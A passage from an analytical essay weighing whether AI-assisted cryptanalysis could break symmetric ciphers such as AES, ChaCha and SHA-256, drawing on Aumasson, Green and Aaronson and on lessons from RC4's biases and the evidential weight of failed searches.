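In his follow-up, Aumasson reported that all his proposals had "passed" the test of time. That seems fair for AES and SHA-3, since attacks on them had made little progress. ChaCha's record is less reassuring. The number of operations needed to attack seven rounds fell from about 2²⁴⁷ in 2008 to 2²³⁸ in 2016, and then to 2¹⁴⁸ by 2025. The exponent dropped by 9 in the first eight years and by 90 in the next nine, so past progress was a poor guide to the size of the next step. The latest attack is still far from practical, since it needs 2¹²⁶ blocks, a quarter of all the blocks that one ChaCha key can produce.

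Daniel Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, considers the eight-round version too risky, but a reader commenting on Aumasson's follow-up points out that the Go programming language uses it to generate random numbers. The reader adds that a popular Rust library uses 12 rounds for the same purpose. If AI brings another sudden improvement in attacks, the eight-round version will be vulnerable long before ChaCha20.

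Aumasson also writes that attackers have almost never compromised a system through cryptanalysis of a modern cipher or hash function. He mentions RC4 in WEP as a possible counterexample, but attributes that failure mainly to misuse. That explanation fits TLS less well, because TLS gave RC4 a fresh key for each connection and the biases alone were enough to recover a cookie. But researchers did this only as a demonstration.

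RC4's history supports keeping the extra rounds, because they protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and RC4 had no such protection. The extra rounds also add little computing time, at least for AES, where Aumasson concedes that removing one round would bring no meaningful gain on modern hardware.

### Are symmetric designs too messy for AI?

Aumasson (2026), responding to Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, predicts that language models will not break any established cryptographic scheme. He quotes Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, whose post *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) also called the AES attack a modest improvement. Green compares designing a symmetric cipher to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. The operations in each round are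 simple, but repeating them gives something "very messy and hard to untangle". Green doubts that adding a lot of machine intelligence would change this much.

Public-key schemes are different because they need a mathematical structure that lets the holder of the private key do what others cannot. Mythos Preview exploited such a structure in HAWK. A symmetric cipher needs no such structure, so its designers try to remove every regularity. Aumasson's example is BLAKE3, a hash function he co-designed, which is a long sequence of XORs, additions and bit rotations. A formula that is simple in terms of XOR becomes complicated after an addition, and vice versa. He doesn't extend the argument to hash functions such as Poseidon, whose designers chose simple algebra.

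Messiness alone did not protect RC4. It mixes additions, swaps and table look-ups, and no tidy algebra describes it either. Its biases came from small coincidences, such as the one that makes 172 slightly too common as a second byte. A long search can find these without any theory of the whole cipher. Green's comparison works better for designs with many rounds, where a coincidence in one round has to persist through all the others.

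Aumasson also thinks language models are unlikely to discover an entirely new kind of attack, because most attacks on symmetric designs are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have already explored thoroughly. But models may not need a new kind of attack, since Mythos Preview made a theoretical attack on 13 rounds of LEA practical. LEA, like BLAKE3, consists of additions, rotations and XORs.

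That result did not extend the attack to more rounds. A similar advance on AES-128 would make the seven-round attack practical, but the full cipher has three more rounds. So the gap between the practical and theoretical attacks in the table may be less dependable than the gap between the theoretical attacks and the full cipher.

He also argues that cryptanalysis is harder for a language model because it depends partly on experiments. Cryptanalysts often measure a bias of around 2⁻¹⁰ without knowing its cause, then infer the existence of related biases too small to measure. This objection was already weak by July 2026, because models were writing and running such experiments themselves.

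Aumasson relies on proofs that systems use their ciphers securely, such as those for counter mode and the sponge construction. In the same post, he reports using language models to check the security proofs in papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading cryptography conference. The models found errors in most of the proofs, although a flawed proof doesn't make the result false. The proofs for counter mode and sponges are probably sound, because they are much older and simpler and many people have checked them, but the proofs for newer modes may not be.

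The evidence supports his prediction well for full-strength AES, ChaCha20 and SHA-3. The prediction is less certain for versions with only one or two more rounds than known attacks can break.

### Which protocols does Aaronson doubt?

Scott Aaronson seems much more pessimistic. In a blog post of November 27, he wrote that it would be a miracle if all current cryptographic protocols survived attack by a new generation of superhuman AI mathematicians, according to *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). He gave this as one reason to take rumours about the AI companies seriously. Another was that most earlier rumours about their mathematical results had turned out to be true.

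It isn't clear from the reported remark which protocols he meant. Three days later, in *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) discussed an algorithm from Anthropic for problems about structured lattices, the kind used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm needs a quantum computer and would be impractically slow even on one. Aaronson called it a huge development but "*not* an imminent danger to current encryption". He added that he had no specific information about anything more urgent, only rumours that he could neither trace nor entirely dismiss.

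*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Aaronson's earlier prediction that some new algorithms would "break currently deployed cryptosystems". The prediction isn't specific to symmetric ciphers. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Aaronson's doubt is compatible with Aumasson's confidence about symmetric designs. If one public-key scheme were broken while AES, ChaCha20 and SHA-256 all remained secure, Aaronson would be right that not every protocol had stayed secure. The two disagree about public-key cryptography, since Aumasson's prediction covers all established schemes. But his arguments are weaker there, because most of them depend on a lack of mathematical structure, and public-key schemes have such structure.

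Green's worst case also leaves symmetric ciphers secure. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that there could be no better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world is choosing new public-key algorithms anyway. Green's exceptions are if AI undermines every hard problem that such algorithms could use, or if we live in Minicrypt, Impagliazzo's world with secure symmetric ciphers but no public-key encryption.

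### How much should a failed search count?

A failed search for a flaw in a cipher is good evidence that the flaw doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it. If a search has probability s of finding a flaw that exists, then finding nothing multiplies the odds that the flaw exists by 1 − s. A search with s = 0.9 cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were, while one with s = 0.01 lowers them by only 1%.

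Tests on one long keystream had an s close to 0 for RC4's second-byte bias, however often testers repeated them. The choice of keys also matters. Sarkar and colleagues note that some of the peaks in RC4's early output are lower with 256-byte keys than with the usual 16-byte ones, so a tester who used only long keys would have seen less of this structure.

Counting how often patterns occur in a modern cipher's output can cover only a tiny part of what might be wrong with it. An AES block has 16 bytes, which gives 120 pairs of bytes and about 7.9 million patterns in which two bytes take particular values. A computer can check all of these. Sets of eight bytes give about 2.4 × 10²³ such patterns, and by chance each would occur on average only once in 2⁶⁴ blocks. No one can search these by counting, so confidence that they are harmless has to come from knowledge of the design.

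Cryptanalysts do have that kind of knowledge for AES. The trail bound rules out a whole class of useful patterns without a search for each one. Reduced-round attacks also show that the methods can find structure when it is there. The same methods that break five and six rounds need far too much computation to be practical at seven, and they have found nothing useful at ten. Nobody had tested the batteries that RC4 passed on a weaker version of the cipher.

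Bitcoin provides an unusual test of SHA-256. Miners search for inputs whose digests, after two applications of the function, begin with many zeros. Aumasson estimated in 2020 that each new block took about 2⁷⁴ evaluations of SHA-256. Anyone who found such inputs noticeably faster than by trial and error could have made a fortune, so people have had a strong reason to look for a shortcut. But the test covers only this one pattern and provides no evidence about collisions.

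The number of years a cipher has survived is a crude measure of how hard people have tried to break it. AES has been available to researchers since 1998, four times as long as RC4 had been public when Mantin and Shamir published the bias they found in it. But if AI systems can do decades of research in weeks, as Aaronson believes they now do in mathematics, most of the effort to attack AES may still be to come. That effort could expose a flaw, or, if it fails, it could be better evidence that AES is secure than all the years so far.

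Outsiders can judge a failed search for attacks only if they know what the researchers tried. Aumasson points out that most cryptanalysis of these designs was unsuccessful and therefore remains unpublished. In November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack, what they tried and how much effort they spent on each. In the same statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the group treats Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on the main cryptosystems based on unstructured lattices as "meaningful evidence". No comparable report exists for AES or SHA-256.

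Someone who finds a serious break may also keep it secret. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, recalls that British intelligence read a coded German telegram in 1917 and arranged its release so that Germany would not suspect the code was broken. AI companies have a more benign reason for secrecy, since publishing a working attack could help criminals. Anthropic and OpenAI are already withholding some of their findings, so the lack of a published attack on AES is weaker evidence that AES is secure than it was a few years ago.
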